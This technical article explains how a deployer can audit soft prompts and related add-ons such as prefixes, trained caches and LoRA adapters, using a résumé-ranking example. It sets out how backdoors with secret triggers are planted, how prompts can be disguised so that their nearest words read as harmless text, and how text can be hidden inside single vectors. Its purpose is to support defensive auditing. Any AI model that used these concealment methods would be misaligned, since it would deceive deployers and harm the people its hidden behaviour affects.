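# Auditing soft prompts: how a deployer can check a learned prompt that no one can read

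## What a soft prompt is and what a deployer needs to know about it

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that goes in front of a language model's input and steers the model towards a particular task. It serves the same purpose as a written instruction but contains only numbers. The supplier trains the soft prompt and hands it over to the deployer, who must decide whether to use it. Because the deployer can't read it like a written instruction, they need another way to find out what it does. The same is true of LoRA adapters, small files of changes to a model's weights that people share in very large numbers.

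### Tokens, embeddings and prompt tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing information between positions through an operation called attention. The last layer's output gives a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights are the numbers that govern all these steps.

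After the first step, the layers handle only vectors, and the input vectors don't have to be embeddings of real tokens. Prompt tuning uses this fact. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, froze every weight of an existing model (the base model), put a few extra vectors in front of the embedded input, and trained only those vectors.

The procedure has a compact description, which Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, set out. Let M be the base model, x an input, y the wanted output and p the soft prompt. Write p + x for the sequence in which the vectors of p come before the embeddings of x. The supplier has a set D of training pairs (x, y) and looks for the p that minimises

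loss(p) = average over (x, y) in D of loss(M(p + x), y).

The loss on a single pair is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y, so it is small when that probability is high. Training starts from an initial p, which may be random numbers or the embeddings of common words. The supplier computes how the loss changes with each number in p, adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats. Lester and colleagues did this for 30,000 steps.

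Khashabi and colleagues point out that training from different random starting points leads to different final prompts. A task therefore has no single correct soft prompt, so a deployer cannot check a file by training another prompt for the same task and comparing the numbers.

Prompt tuning works well enough to be useful to a supplier. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, Lester and colleagues found that it performed as well as training all the weights once the base model had 11 billion of them, and it required storing over 20,000 times fewer numbers per task. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) reports that researchers have since used soft prompts for text classification, extracting relations from text and drug discovery.

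Their own soft prompts, for example, each have 20 vectors and belong to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available Meta model with about 8 billion weights. An embedding in this model has 4,096 numbers, so the whole prompt has 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers and takes up about 164 kilobytes at two bytes per number. This is tiny compared with the model but large compared with a 20-token written instruction, which is 20 choices from the vocabulary.

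### Prefixes, caches and adapters

Prefix tuning, which came a few months before prompt tuning, is one of several add-ons that resemble soft prompts but act at different places inside the model. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) also puts trained vectors in front of the input, but at every layer. The supplier of a soft prompt chooses only what enters the first layer and leaves the model to compute the later layers' values at those positions, while the supplier of a prefix fixes those values too.

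At each layer, those internal values consist of a key and a value for every position. Attention compares each later position with the keys to determine how much of each value that position takes in. Models normally save the keys and values of text they have already processed in a key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained such a cache directly to stand in for a long document, using a process they describe as essentially equivalent to prefix tuning. On their benchmarks, the trained caches matched the quality of answers given with the whole document in the input and used 38.6 times less memory. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), at Amazon, extended the idea to collections of several hundred documents with one cache for each. A trained cache carries the content of documents as well as a way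 of behaving, so an auditor has much more to account for than with a typical soft prompt.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) changes the model's weights. It takes a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns and adds the product BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is small. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. Training adjusts only A and B. Lester and colleagues pointed out that an older kind of adapter, made of small extra layers, changes the function the model applies to its input, while a soft prompt leaves that function alone and adds to the input. LoRA also changes the function.

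The sizes below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and, at each layer, keys and values of 1,024 numbers each.

| Add-on | What the supplier trains | Effect on the base model | Example size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Vectors at the input | Weights unchanged; extra input | 20 vectors: 81,920 numbers |
| Prefix | Keys and values at every layer | Weights unchanged; fixed internal values at the added positions | 20 positions: 1,310,720 numbers |
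| Trained cache | Keys and values at every layer, usually for many more positions | The same as for a prefix | 1,000 positions: 65,536,000 numbers |
| LoRA adapter | The matrices A and B | Changed weight matrices | Rank 16 on two attention matrices per layer: 6,815,744 numbers |

Because prompt tuning doesn't change the weights, removing a soft prompt restores the base model exactly. The same is true of prefixes, trained caches, and LoRA adapters kept in their own files. But deployers often merge an adapter into the weights, storing W + BA in place of W, because the merged model runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting BA recovers W, but rounding can leave small differences, so keeping an untouched copy of the base model is safer.

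Being able to remove a soft prompt exactly is useful in an audit as well as in an emergency. The deployer can run the same input with and without the soft prompt, keeping all other settings fixed, and attribute any difference in the model's output probabilities to the soft prompt.

### Where these files change hands

Security researchers have cited the trade in prompts as a reason to worry about soft prompts. *PoisonPrompt* (Yao, Lou and Qin, 2023) describes a marketplace where prompt engineers sell prompts to users, and a proposed business model, Prompt-as-a-Service, in which engineers license prompts to companies that run language models. But the marketplace it cites, PromptBase, sells written prompts, so it is weak evidence of a trade in soft ones.

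Counts of public files suggest that people rarely share soft prompts. The company Hugging Face hosts the largest public collection of models and add-ons. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved the configuration files of 49,982 add-ons there and reported 640 uses of prompt tuning and 608 of prefix tuning. If those two counts cover the whole set, each method accounts for a little over 1% of it. In June 2026, Hugging Face published its own estimate in *Beyond LoRA*. Of 20,834 sampled model descriptions that mentioned exactly one technique of this family, 20,509 (98.4%) mentioned LoRA, leaving 325 for all the other techniques together.

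The most recent count is narrower in scope and favors LoRA even more heavily. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) covers public adapters for seven widely used base models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as of 24 November 2026. Of 7,077 repositories with a readable configuration file, 7,051 held a valid LoRA configuration, so at most 26 held anything else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise rates LoRA "Standard" and both prompt tuning and prefix tuning "Niche".

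LoRA adapters, by contrast, circulate freely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that public hubs host hundreds of thousands of them and that users often deploy them after no more than a quick sanity check. In one snapshot of 156,438 adapter repositories, cited in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, the top 10% accounted for 94.2% of downloads. A fault in one popular adapter could therefore reach a large share of users.

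Users share add-ons for image generators on Civitai, which *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) mentions alongside Hugging Face. Some of the files hobbyists share closely resemble soft prompts. Such a file contains one or a few learned embeddings that stand for a made-up word, which the user types into an ordinary text prompt to produce a style or an object. It is unclear how common these files are in 2026. Hugging Face sampled 10,000 files from an image-generation site and identified 7,111 as LoRA adapters, but gave no figure for embeddings.

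A deployer in late 2026 is thus far more likely to receive a LoRA adapter than a soft prompt. Public counts miss private work, such as a soft prompt that a contractor trains for one client, and nobody seems to have measured how common that is. Soft prompts are still worth studying because they are the simplest form of the problem, since the base model is unchanged and everything new is in a small block of numbers. Trained caches, which belong to the same family, are also under active development.

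### The résumé ranker

Khashabi and colleagues imagine a supplier that trains a soft prompt to rank résumés by the applicants' qualifications and merits, and a firm that is considering using it. "Whether intentionally or not", the prompt also disadvantages a minority group. To reassure the firm, the supplier replaces each vector with the vocabulary word whose embedding is nearest and presents the result, which reads as a harmless description of the task. However, this description need not match what the prompt does. The firm tries the prompt on some résumés and sees nothing wrong, because its test set includes nobody from the affected group.

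The firm wants to establish that the soft prompt does the stated task and that it does nothing else that matters.

The firm can check the claim about the task with ordinary testing. It runs the model on résumés whose correct ranking it already knows and counts how often the result is right. If the test résumés resemble those that arrive later, the score is a fair estimate of future performance, and a larger test set makes the estimate more precise.

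The claim that the prompt does nothing else that matters is much harder to support. It covers every input the model may meet, including kinds the firm didn't think to collect, and it has no definite meaning until the firm decides which behaviours matter. Training doesn't help to support the claim, because the loss measures only how well the outputs fit the training pairs, and two soft prompts with the same loss can behave quite differently on other inputs.

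A good test score can easily hide a serious fault. Suppose the affected group makes up 2% of applicants and the firm tests 100 résumés drawn at random. There is a 13% chance that the sample contains no member of the group. On average it contains two, and if the model misjudges both, accuracy falls by two percentage points. With 100 test cases and a true accuracy near 90%, chance alone commonly moves the score by three points. The main difficulty is knowing which bias to test for. A firm that already suspected this one could gather a few hundred résumés from members of the group and would probably find the problem in an afternoon.

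The bias could have arisen by accident. If the training pairs record a company's past hiring decisions, and those decisions were unfair, a prompt that reproduces them well will also reproduce the unfairness, and the supplier may not know. This kind of fault appears whenever the prompt is used on the affected applicants, so testing on a wider range of applicants makes the firm more likely to find it. An honest supplier can also help, such as by showing the firm the training data.

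A deployer loses both of these advantages if the supplier is dishonest. Such a supplier has reason to withhold the data and can hide the unwanted behaviour during testing, usually with a backdoor, which is behaviour planted to appear only on certain inputs. The feature of an input that activates the backdoor is its trigger. In the résumé ranker, the trigger might be an odd phrase under "hobbies" that sends any applicant who uses it to the top of the list, and no reasonable collection of test résumés would contain that phrase.

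Researchers measure a backdoor by clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. Lelle trained a LoRA adapter to recognise prompt injections, which are inputs written to hijack a language model. When the training data was clean, the adapter had a clean accuracy of 95.7%, and the trigger phrase worked on 1.7% of the attacks. When 25 poisoned examples were added to the training data, clean accuracy was again 95.7%, but the attack success rate was 100%. Yao and colleagues planted backdoors in soft prompts too, with attack success rates above 90%, and this reduced accuracy by less than 10%.

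A deployer can measure only the clean accuracy. Computing the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the supplier keeps secret.

Lelle lists what the recipient of an adapter has to work with, and most of the list also applies to soft prompts. The deployer has the file, the complete base model and a description of the task, and can write any test input and observe the result. Some deployers also have a comparable add-on that they trained themselves or have reason to trust. The deployer does not have the training data, does not know any trigger or the output tied to it, and cannot verify the supplier's account of who made the file and how.

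The deployer of a soft prompt has more access to the model than someone who tests it through a web service and sees only its answers. The deployer can inspect every vector in the prompt, follow its effects through each layer of the base model, and compute how any output would change if a number in the prompt were different.

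## Reading a soft prompt by its nearest words

The supplier in the résumé example read the soft prompt by its nearest words. This method, called vocabulary projection, needs only the prompt file and the base model's table of embeddings, and it takes seconds. It always produces words, because every vector has a nearest word. Research since 2021 has found that these words mostly don't describe what the prompt does. A supplier can also make chosen words appear.

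### From a vector to a word

"Nearest" needs a definition. Khashabi and colleagues use the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For a vector v in the soft prompt and a word w with embedding e(w),

projection(v) = the word w with the largest v · e(w).

Repeating this at every position turns a prompt of 20 vectors into a string of 20 tokens.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1). The vector (0.9, 0.1) has a dot product of 0.9 with "good" and 0.1 with "bad", so it projects to "good". The vector (3, 2.9) also projects to "good", although its dot products, 3 and 2.9, are nearly equal and it lies 3.5 units from (0.9, 0.1). The vector (2.9, 3) is only 0.14 units from (3, 2.9) but projects to "bad". The projection keeps only the word with the larger dot product and discards everything else about the vector,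 including how close the other word's dot product was.

Many researchers instead use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It at least gives the auditor a measure of closeness. For example, the cosine similarity between "good" and (0.9, 0.1) is 0.99, but between "good" and (3, 2.9) it is 0.72. Under either rule, making a vector ten times longer doesn't change its nearest word.

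The dot-product rule comes from the model's output step. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that Khashabi and colleagues studied, scores each possible next token by the dot product of the last layer's vector with that token's embedding, and training makes those scores meaningful. But at the input, the first layer accepts any vector, and no part of training links a vector between words to the nearest word.

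Early results still looked promising. Lester and colleagues found that the five nearest neighbours of a trained vector were usually related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while those of random vectors from the same space were not. They also trained prompts on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, about 20% of which concern nature or science. The nearest words often included "science", "technology" and "engineering", which suggested that the prompts worked partly by setting a topic. However, the words made little sense when read in order, and in prompts of 100 vectors several positions often had the same neighbours.

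### Prompts that do one task and read as another

Khashabi and colleagues hypothesized that for any task and any text, there is a soft prompt that projects to that text and still does the task nearly as well as the best soft prompt of the same length. The text can be irrelevant to the task or even contradict it. They call this hypothesis prompt waywardness.

To find such prompts, they added a term to the training loss:

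new loss(p) = loss(p) + γ × (squared distance between p and the embeddings of the target text) / L.

Here L is the number of vectors and γ sets how strongly training pulls them towards the target text. With γ = 0, this is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ would put the vectors exactly on the target text's embeddings, so the prompt would be the target text itself and would perform poorly on the task. The main experiments used γ = 0.01.

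The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. The researchers used five classification datasets and 62 target texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. They trained disguised prompts for every combination of dataset and target, with three random seeds each, and compared them with undisguised prompts of the same length. Both kinds started from the embeddings of the target text.

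They measured the disguise by word overlap, an F1 score that combines the share of target words that appear in the projection with the share of projected words that appear in the target. An overlap of 94% generally means one wrong word. The last column of the table comes from a separate control, in which the target text described the task truthfully.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy, undisguised → disguised | Relative loss | Word overlap | Relative loss with a true description |
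|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, 2 ratings | 92.4% → 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% | 1.0% |
| SST-5: film reviews, 5 ratings | 50.3% → 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| AGNews: topic of a news item | 88.1% → 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% | 1.4% |
| Subj: subjective or objective sentence | 90.5% → 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| TREC: type of answer a question needs | 88.0% → 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% | 0.5% |

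Disguising the prompts lowered their accuracy by 1.4% on average. The overlap was at least 94% on four of the five datasets. It was 86% on TREC, possibly because good prompts for that dataset are hard to learn in the first place. One prompt that sorted news items with 89.2% accuracy projected, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. Another, which rated film reviews, projected to a line of C++ code.

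Wrong words sometimes revealed the task. Some of the film-review prompts, for example, had "terrible" in the middle of otherwise unrelated text. An auditor can't rely on such words to detect a disguise, because a supplier can remove them by raising γ. In the researchers' tests on SST-2 and AGNews, the overlap could be brought near 100% while reducing accuracy by less than 1%.

Longer prompts were easier to disguise. With only four vectors, the overlap stayed below 60%, because such a short prompt has little room to satisfy both demands. With 14 or more, the overlap came close to 100% and accuracy barely fell. The disguise also reduced accuracy less on larger models. On SST-2, with the overlap above 98%, the relative loss shrank from 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to 0.2% on the largest, which has 1.5 billion. If that trend continues, a disguise would barely reduce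 accuracy on current models, which are many times larger.

The most telling evidence comes from a control in which the researchers wrote five true descriptions for each dataset and repeated the training. If the projected words were related to a prompt's function, it should be easier to train a prompt for a task when it must also project to a description of that task. But the average loss was 1.6%, about the same as for irrelevant text.

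These experiments show that a supplier who knows the deployer will read a prompt's nearest words can choose what those words are. This deliberate case matters most for an audit, and each run of training and testing took only about six minutes on one GPU. The experiments cover only classification on small models, and they don't measure how often the projection of an honestly trained prompt misleads.

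### Why so many prompts share one reading

Half of the explanation is that every word has a whole region of vectors that project to it, as in the two-word example. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for any rule based on a distance. If d is the distance from a word's embedding e to the nearest other embedding, then any vector closer to e than d/2 is more than d/2 away from every other embedding, so it projects to the same word as e. The dot product isn't strictly a distance, but it also gives infinitely many vectors for each reading, since 2v and 10v always project to the same word as v. Training can therefore move each vector within its region without changing any projected word.

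Khashabi and colleagues suggest that one region can contain prompts for such different tasks because the model is deep. A vector at the input passes through every layer, and the layers can turn a small difference at the start into a large one at the end. Even a narrow region around a word can therefore contain prompts for many tasks. This intuition is unproven, but it fits the results on model size, because the larger GPT-2 models also have more layers.

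An honest supplier can't solve the problem by rewarding readable projections during training. Khashabi and colleagues note that a prompt can score well on both usefulness and readability while the fluent text it projects to has nothing to do with the task.

### Where trained vectors lie

A disguised prompt is designed to stay near real words, but ordinary training often produces a prompt that isn't near any. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature* (2023), Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found soft prompts in regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. They concluded that comparing soft prompts directly with words may be misleading, and that prompts nobody can interpret could make deployed models vulnerable to manipulation.

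This seems to conflict with the neat word groups that Lester and colleagues saw. *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control* (Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the two. Sedov and colleagues trained prompts of 20 vectors for Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, and varied the starting values and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Some combinations left the trained vectors among the vocabulary embeddings and others left them far away. The prompts worked equally well in either place, although training took longer when it started from distant values. A prompt's closeness to words therefore depends on the supplier's settings and is weak evidence of its quality. But Sedov and colleagues judged positions largely from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances in a space of thousands of dimensions.

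Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026), in *Are All Models Multimodal?*, measured how close an unusual kind of soft prompt lies to real tokens in the full space. They trained a single layer to convert a speech encoder's output into input vectors for an unchanged language model, one vector for each short slice of audio. The median cosine between such a vector and its nearest token was 0.11 to 0.14, depending on the model and encoder, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a real token and its nearest other token. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, none of 12,000 speech vectors had a cosine above 0.19 with any token. Yet that model could transcribe clearly spoken sentences from one encoder's vectors with only 3.24% of the words wrong, so the vectors carried almost the exact wording without being close to any token.

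Closeness to words doesn't guarantee that a model can use a vector, either. Kielian and colleagues also used linear maps to move the speech vectors into a second language model. One type of map placed them about as close to the second model's tokens as real tokens are to each other, with cosines of 0.42 to 0.63. The second model still got at least half of the words wrong in every utterance. These vectors change with every recording, so the exact figures may not apply to a fixed prompt for one task, but they show that a vector's distance to the vocabulary is a poor guide to what a model can get out of it.

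### The starting words persist

When a projection does consist of recognisable words, they are often the words that training started from. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*. They paired an original model with an expert, a version of the same model trained further by reinforcement learning (rewards for correct answers) in an area such as mathematics or programming. They then trained a prompt of 256 vectors to make the original model behave like the expert. In 22 of 23 settings, the prompt recovered at least 90% of the expert's improvement.

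Zhang and colleagues started prompts for six models from randomly sampled vocabulary words, then looked up each vector's nearest word after training. In each model, between 84% and 100% of the vectors were still nearest to their starting word. But in five of the models the vectors had moved a long way, with a median cosine to the starting word of only 0.25 to 0.34. At such a cosine, the starting word's direction accounts for 6–12% of the vector's squared length. The starting word can still be the nearest because unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the other words are even further away.

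The sixth prompt, for mathematics on the 20-billion-weight model GPT-OSS-Swallow-20B, barely changed direction in training. Its median cosine to the starting words was 0.999, so its projection is in effect the random list it started from. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for each next token with the expert's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree. The prompt reduced the average divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap, while the starting vectors had closed only 2% before training. Two prompts with practically the same nearest words therefore had very different effects. Part of the change may lie in the lengths of the vectors, which both cosine and projection ignore.

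Zhang and colleagues worked out what the mathematics prompt does from its effect on the outputs. It made tokens such as "But", "Check" and the question mark more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely. With the prompt, the model checked intermediate results where it had previously moved on. A list of random words could not have revealed this. Written instructions to check each step closed at most 2.1% of the gap, so even a fair summary of the behaviour did not reproduce it.

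Other studies also found that the words a soft prompt starts from can remain its nearest words after training. Lester and colleagues found that when training started from the names of the possible answers, those names often remained among the nearest words. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a single trained token that started as the word "thing" ended far from it on two of three base models, but "thing" was still its nearest word.

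Starting words also explain some projections that look like successes. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes tokens that are each trained to make a model follow one instruction, such as answering in French. The nearest word to the French token was "French", with a cosine of 0.44 to 0.52, and tokens that set a length limit were nearest to numbers such as "50". These readings are correct, but each token started from the average embedding of the words in its own instruction, so the right answer was present before training. A further token, for combining two instructions, started from zero, and its nearest words were close to random, with cosines of about 0.1.

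A dishonest supplier may therefore not even need the extra loss term. If the supplier starts the prompt from the words of a harmless description and trains it in the ordinary way, most of those words will probably still be among its nearest words at the end.

### Using the nearest words as a prompt

A direct way to test a projection is to replace the soft prompt with the projected words and measure how much of its effect remains. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) includes such a test and is the best recent evidence for nearest-word reading. The base model, Qwen3-VL-8B, takes images and text, and the task was to find and outline objects in specialised images such as aerial photographs. Each soft prompt had one to three vectors, initialised to the embedding of a space character and, for most datasets, placed between the image and the text.

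The nearest text tokens kept about a quarter of the trained prompt's gain, although the main text states that they keep most of it. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average score over nine datasets was 8.9 without a prompt, 13.1 with the trained prompt and 9.9 with its nearest tokens. The tokens beat the unprompted model on six datasets, where they kept about a third of the gain, and did worse than no prompt on two. On the remaining dataset every score was zero. These shares are rough because each prompt came from a single training run, and retraining with other seeds typically changed the scores by more than a quarter.

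The detection prompt's words partly worked, but the mathematics prompt's words did almost nothing. The mathematics prompt has to supply more. The detection query already names the objects to look for, so a prompt can help by changing the model's behavior slightly, and one or two ordinary tokens may provide some of that change. The mathematics prompt changes how the model reasons throughout a long answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model draws different information from the prompt's 256 vectors in different parts of the answer. The two percentages also can't be compared directly, because one is based on a detection score and the other on a token-by-token comparison of probabilities.

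The detection prompts also learned information that did not show in their nearest words. When the researchers removed the object's name from the query, the trained vectors had to replace it. The image fragments nearest to those vectors then showed the object, while the nearest text tokens stayed close to the starting token.

A small experiment in the same work gives even stronger evidence against nearest-word reading. The researchers trained four prompts of ten vectors each for a smaller model, two for adding numbers and two for multiplying them. The prompts produced exactly the right answer on 86% to 100% of test examples. All 40 vectors had the same nearest token, a rare musical symbol, with cosines of about 0.8. An auditor relying on the nearest tokens could not have told the addition prompts from the multiplication prompts, and the high cosines would have made the reading look trustworthy.

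In a 2026 review of this work, Kongsomjit and colleagues describe nearest-word projections as often misleading or uninformative, and in some cases contrary to the task. A deployer can learn from a sensible-looking projection which region each vector falls in, but can't tell from the projection alone whether the words reflect the task, the supplier's starting point or a deliberate disguise. Gibberish isn't a sign of dishonesty, because honest training often produces it. Projection takes little effort, so it is still worth running for leads. If the name of an ethnic group turned up in the résumé ranker's projection, the firm would have good reason to test how the prompt treats that group, but the name's absence would not be reassuring.

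Running the projected words in place of the soft prompt is a firmer check than reading them. If the words perform as well on the deployer's own tests, the deployer can use them and discard the file, along with anything else the vectors contained. If they do worse, the shortfall measures how much the reading leaves out. A match doesn't make the original file safe to use, because the tests would miss a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain.

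## How much text one vector can hold

Vocabulary projection gives one word per vector, so a prompt of 20 vectors reads as 20 words, but the vectors can hold far more. Researchers have made a language model reproduce more than a thousand tokens of chosen text from a single input vector, so length is a very poor guide to how much a soft prompt contains. However, the vectors in these experiments also damaged the model's other abilities, and making a model recite a text is different from giving it an instruction it can apply.

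### The upper bound

If a vector has d numbers of b bits each, it can take at most 2^(d × b) different values, so it can't tell apart more texts than that. Picking one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most log2 V bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, therefore bound the number of tokens L that one vector can specify by

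L ≤ (d × b) / log2 V.

An input vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, which take up 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. Identifying one token in the vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so one vector can hold at most about 1,931 tokens. By the same calculation, a typical prompt of 20 vectors for the larger Llama-3.1-8B can hold at most about 77,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

This bound applies to arbitrary sequences of tokens. Ordinary text is partly predictable and needs fewer bits per token, so a vector could in principle hold more of it. But the formula does not account for whether a model with fixed weights can recover the bits.

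### Recovering text from one vector

To measure how much text one vector can hold, Kuratov and colleagues put one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted it to make every token as probable as possible, given the vector and the preceding tokens. This is prompt tuning with a single text as the entire training set. They used 50 book extracts at each of several lengths to find the greatest length at which the model still predicted over 99% of the tokens correctly. They also tried sequences of random words, which a model can't predict from its knowledge of language.

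| Base model | Longest book text (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Information gain, books (bits) | Information gain, random (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The Llama models did equally well on fan fiction published after October 2024, which was too recent to be in their training data, so they weren't simply recalling books they had memorised.

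Information gain measures what the vector itself contributes. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log2 p bits, and the sum of these costs over a text is its cross-entropy, H. Then

information gain = H(text without the vector) − H(text with the vector).

If the model gives the next token a probability of 1/8 without the vector and nearly 1 with it, the vector has supplied about 3 bits. For each Llama model, the total number of bits supplied was similar for books and for random words, although the random texts were much shorter. A vector can therefore hold a roughly fixed number of bits, which cover more tokens when the text is easy to predict.

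The gain for Llama-3.1-8B is only about 7% of the 65,536 bits in its input vector, but that is plenty for a hidden instruction. A 50-token instruction at 5 bits per token would take 250 bits, about a twentieth of the gain. Capacity also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B could reproduce 7,168 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that 128 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B could hold all of *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens.

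### Why 99% accuracy can still fail

These accuracy figures come from teacher forcing, a test in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it got some of them wrong. In normal use, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that this difference can be very large. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors reached 99.1% accuracy with teacher forcing, but only 0.4% when the model generated the text freely. The model got the first two tokens wrong every time, so it went on to continue a different text. In another set of runs, teacher-forced accuracy was 99.96% and free generation averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. That spread suggests that the model reproduced some texts almost completely and others hardly at all.

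Their own method trains a vector to reproduce the first token of a text exactly, then the first two, and so on. Each stage starts from the previous vector, and the process stops when a fixed training budget no longer gives a perfect match. Llama-3.1-8B freely reproduced 1,438 tokens on average (standard deviation 380), and 1,064 in a separate set of runs. The earlier study's estimate of capacity was therefore roughly right, even though many vectors trained with its method would not have produced their text.

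How much text a vector can hold also depends on the model. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B and briefly retrained what remained, a vector held 97 tokens. When they kept the first four layers, it held 400. Neither study tested models above 8 billion weights, and a vector may well hold more in a larger model.

A deployer can find text stored this way by running the model on the soft prompt alone and reading the output. A supplier might be able to evade this check by storing text that the model produces only after a particular passage. Tarasov and colleagues tested SmolLM2-1.7B with 128 to 1,024 tokens of ordinary text between the vector and the text it had to store. The vector still held about 360 tokens, compared with 335 when nothing came between. Stored text can therefore follow a particular passage, but the experiment didn't check whether it stays hidden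 after other passages.

As with other soft prompts, comparing a vector's numbers with those of a known vector doesn't help an auditor. Even vectors trained for the same text from the same starting point ended up far apart and nearly at right angles to each other when the learning rates differed.

### Reciting a text and using it

Tarasov and colleagues also tested whether a model can still do other tasks when its input includes such a vector. For each question in a multiple-choice test, they trained a vector to reproduce the question's opening passage, then added the vector to the model's usual input, just before the text of that passage.

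On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. Guessing would give 25%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions for which the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero because the model gave no usable answers. A random vector did little harm, so the drop came from the trained vector's contents and not just from adding an unfamiliar input.

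Blocking the model's attention to the vector in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on HellaSwag, but the model could then no longer reproduce the text. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector can make the model produce a sequence of tokens without encoding the content in a form the model can use for anything else.

The cramming experiments show that a deployer can't rule out a complicated hidden instruction on the grounds that it's too long to fit in one vector. They don't measure how long an instruction a vector can carry, because they test whether the model can recite a text, not whether it can apply a rule. The résumé ranker must apply its rule to applicants it has never seen, and a vector that makes the model recite 1,438 tokens doesn't necessarily carry 1,438 tokens' worth of rules.

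A deployer can check for the lost ability by comparing scores on unrelated tasks with and without the prompt. The passages in HellaSwag are short, so a vector doesn't have to be near its limit to cause visible damage. But a drop doesn't prove that a prompt hides text, because a prompt honestly trained to output only rankings may also lower scores on exam questions. Normal scores don't rule out hidden text either, because the training in these experiments rewarded only reproduction, and a supplier could also reward normal performance on other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues describe combining perfect reproduction with usable content as the central open problem, but a dishonest supplier seldom needs to reproduce a text word for word.

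### What a prefix can make a fixed model do

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi found a strict mathematical limit on what a prefix can do within a single attention layer. The limit also applies to soft prompts, since every soft prompt is equivalent to some prefix.

Let A(i, j) be the share of attention that position i gives to position j of the input. A prefix vector s takes a share a(i) for itself, and the other shares shrink in proportion:

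new A(i, j) = (1 − a(i)) × A(i, j).

If a word gave 60% of its attention to one word and 40% to another, and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30% and 20%. Their ratio is unchanged. The layer's output becomes

new output(i) = a(i) × Ws + (1 − a(i)) × old output(i),

where W is one of the model's fixed matrices. The prefix can only mix in the constant vector Ws, in an amount that varies with the input. Through this change it can affect attention in later layers, but less freely than a change to the weights can.

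Petrov and colleagues tested this on very small models. A model that had learned to sort digits in ascending order got 0% correct on descending order with any prefix they trained, but 85% after they retrained all its weights. A model that had learned four tasks performed one of them at random until it was given a prefix for a particular task, and then it performed that task at least 90% of the time. A prefix could also combine two skills the model already had, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy. Prefixes failed at a counting task that needed a new attention pattern, while a LoRA adapter with the same number of trained values reached 92% accuracy.

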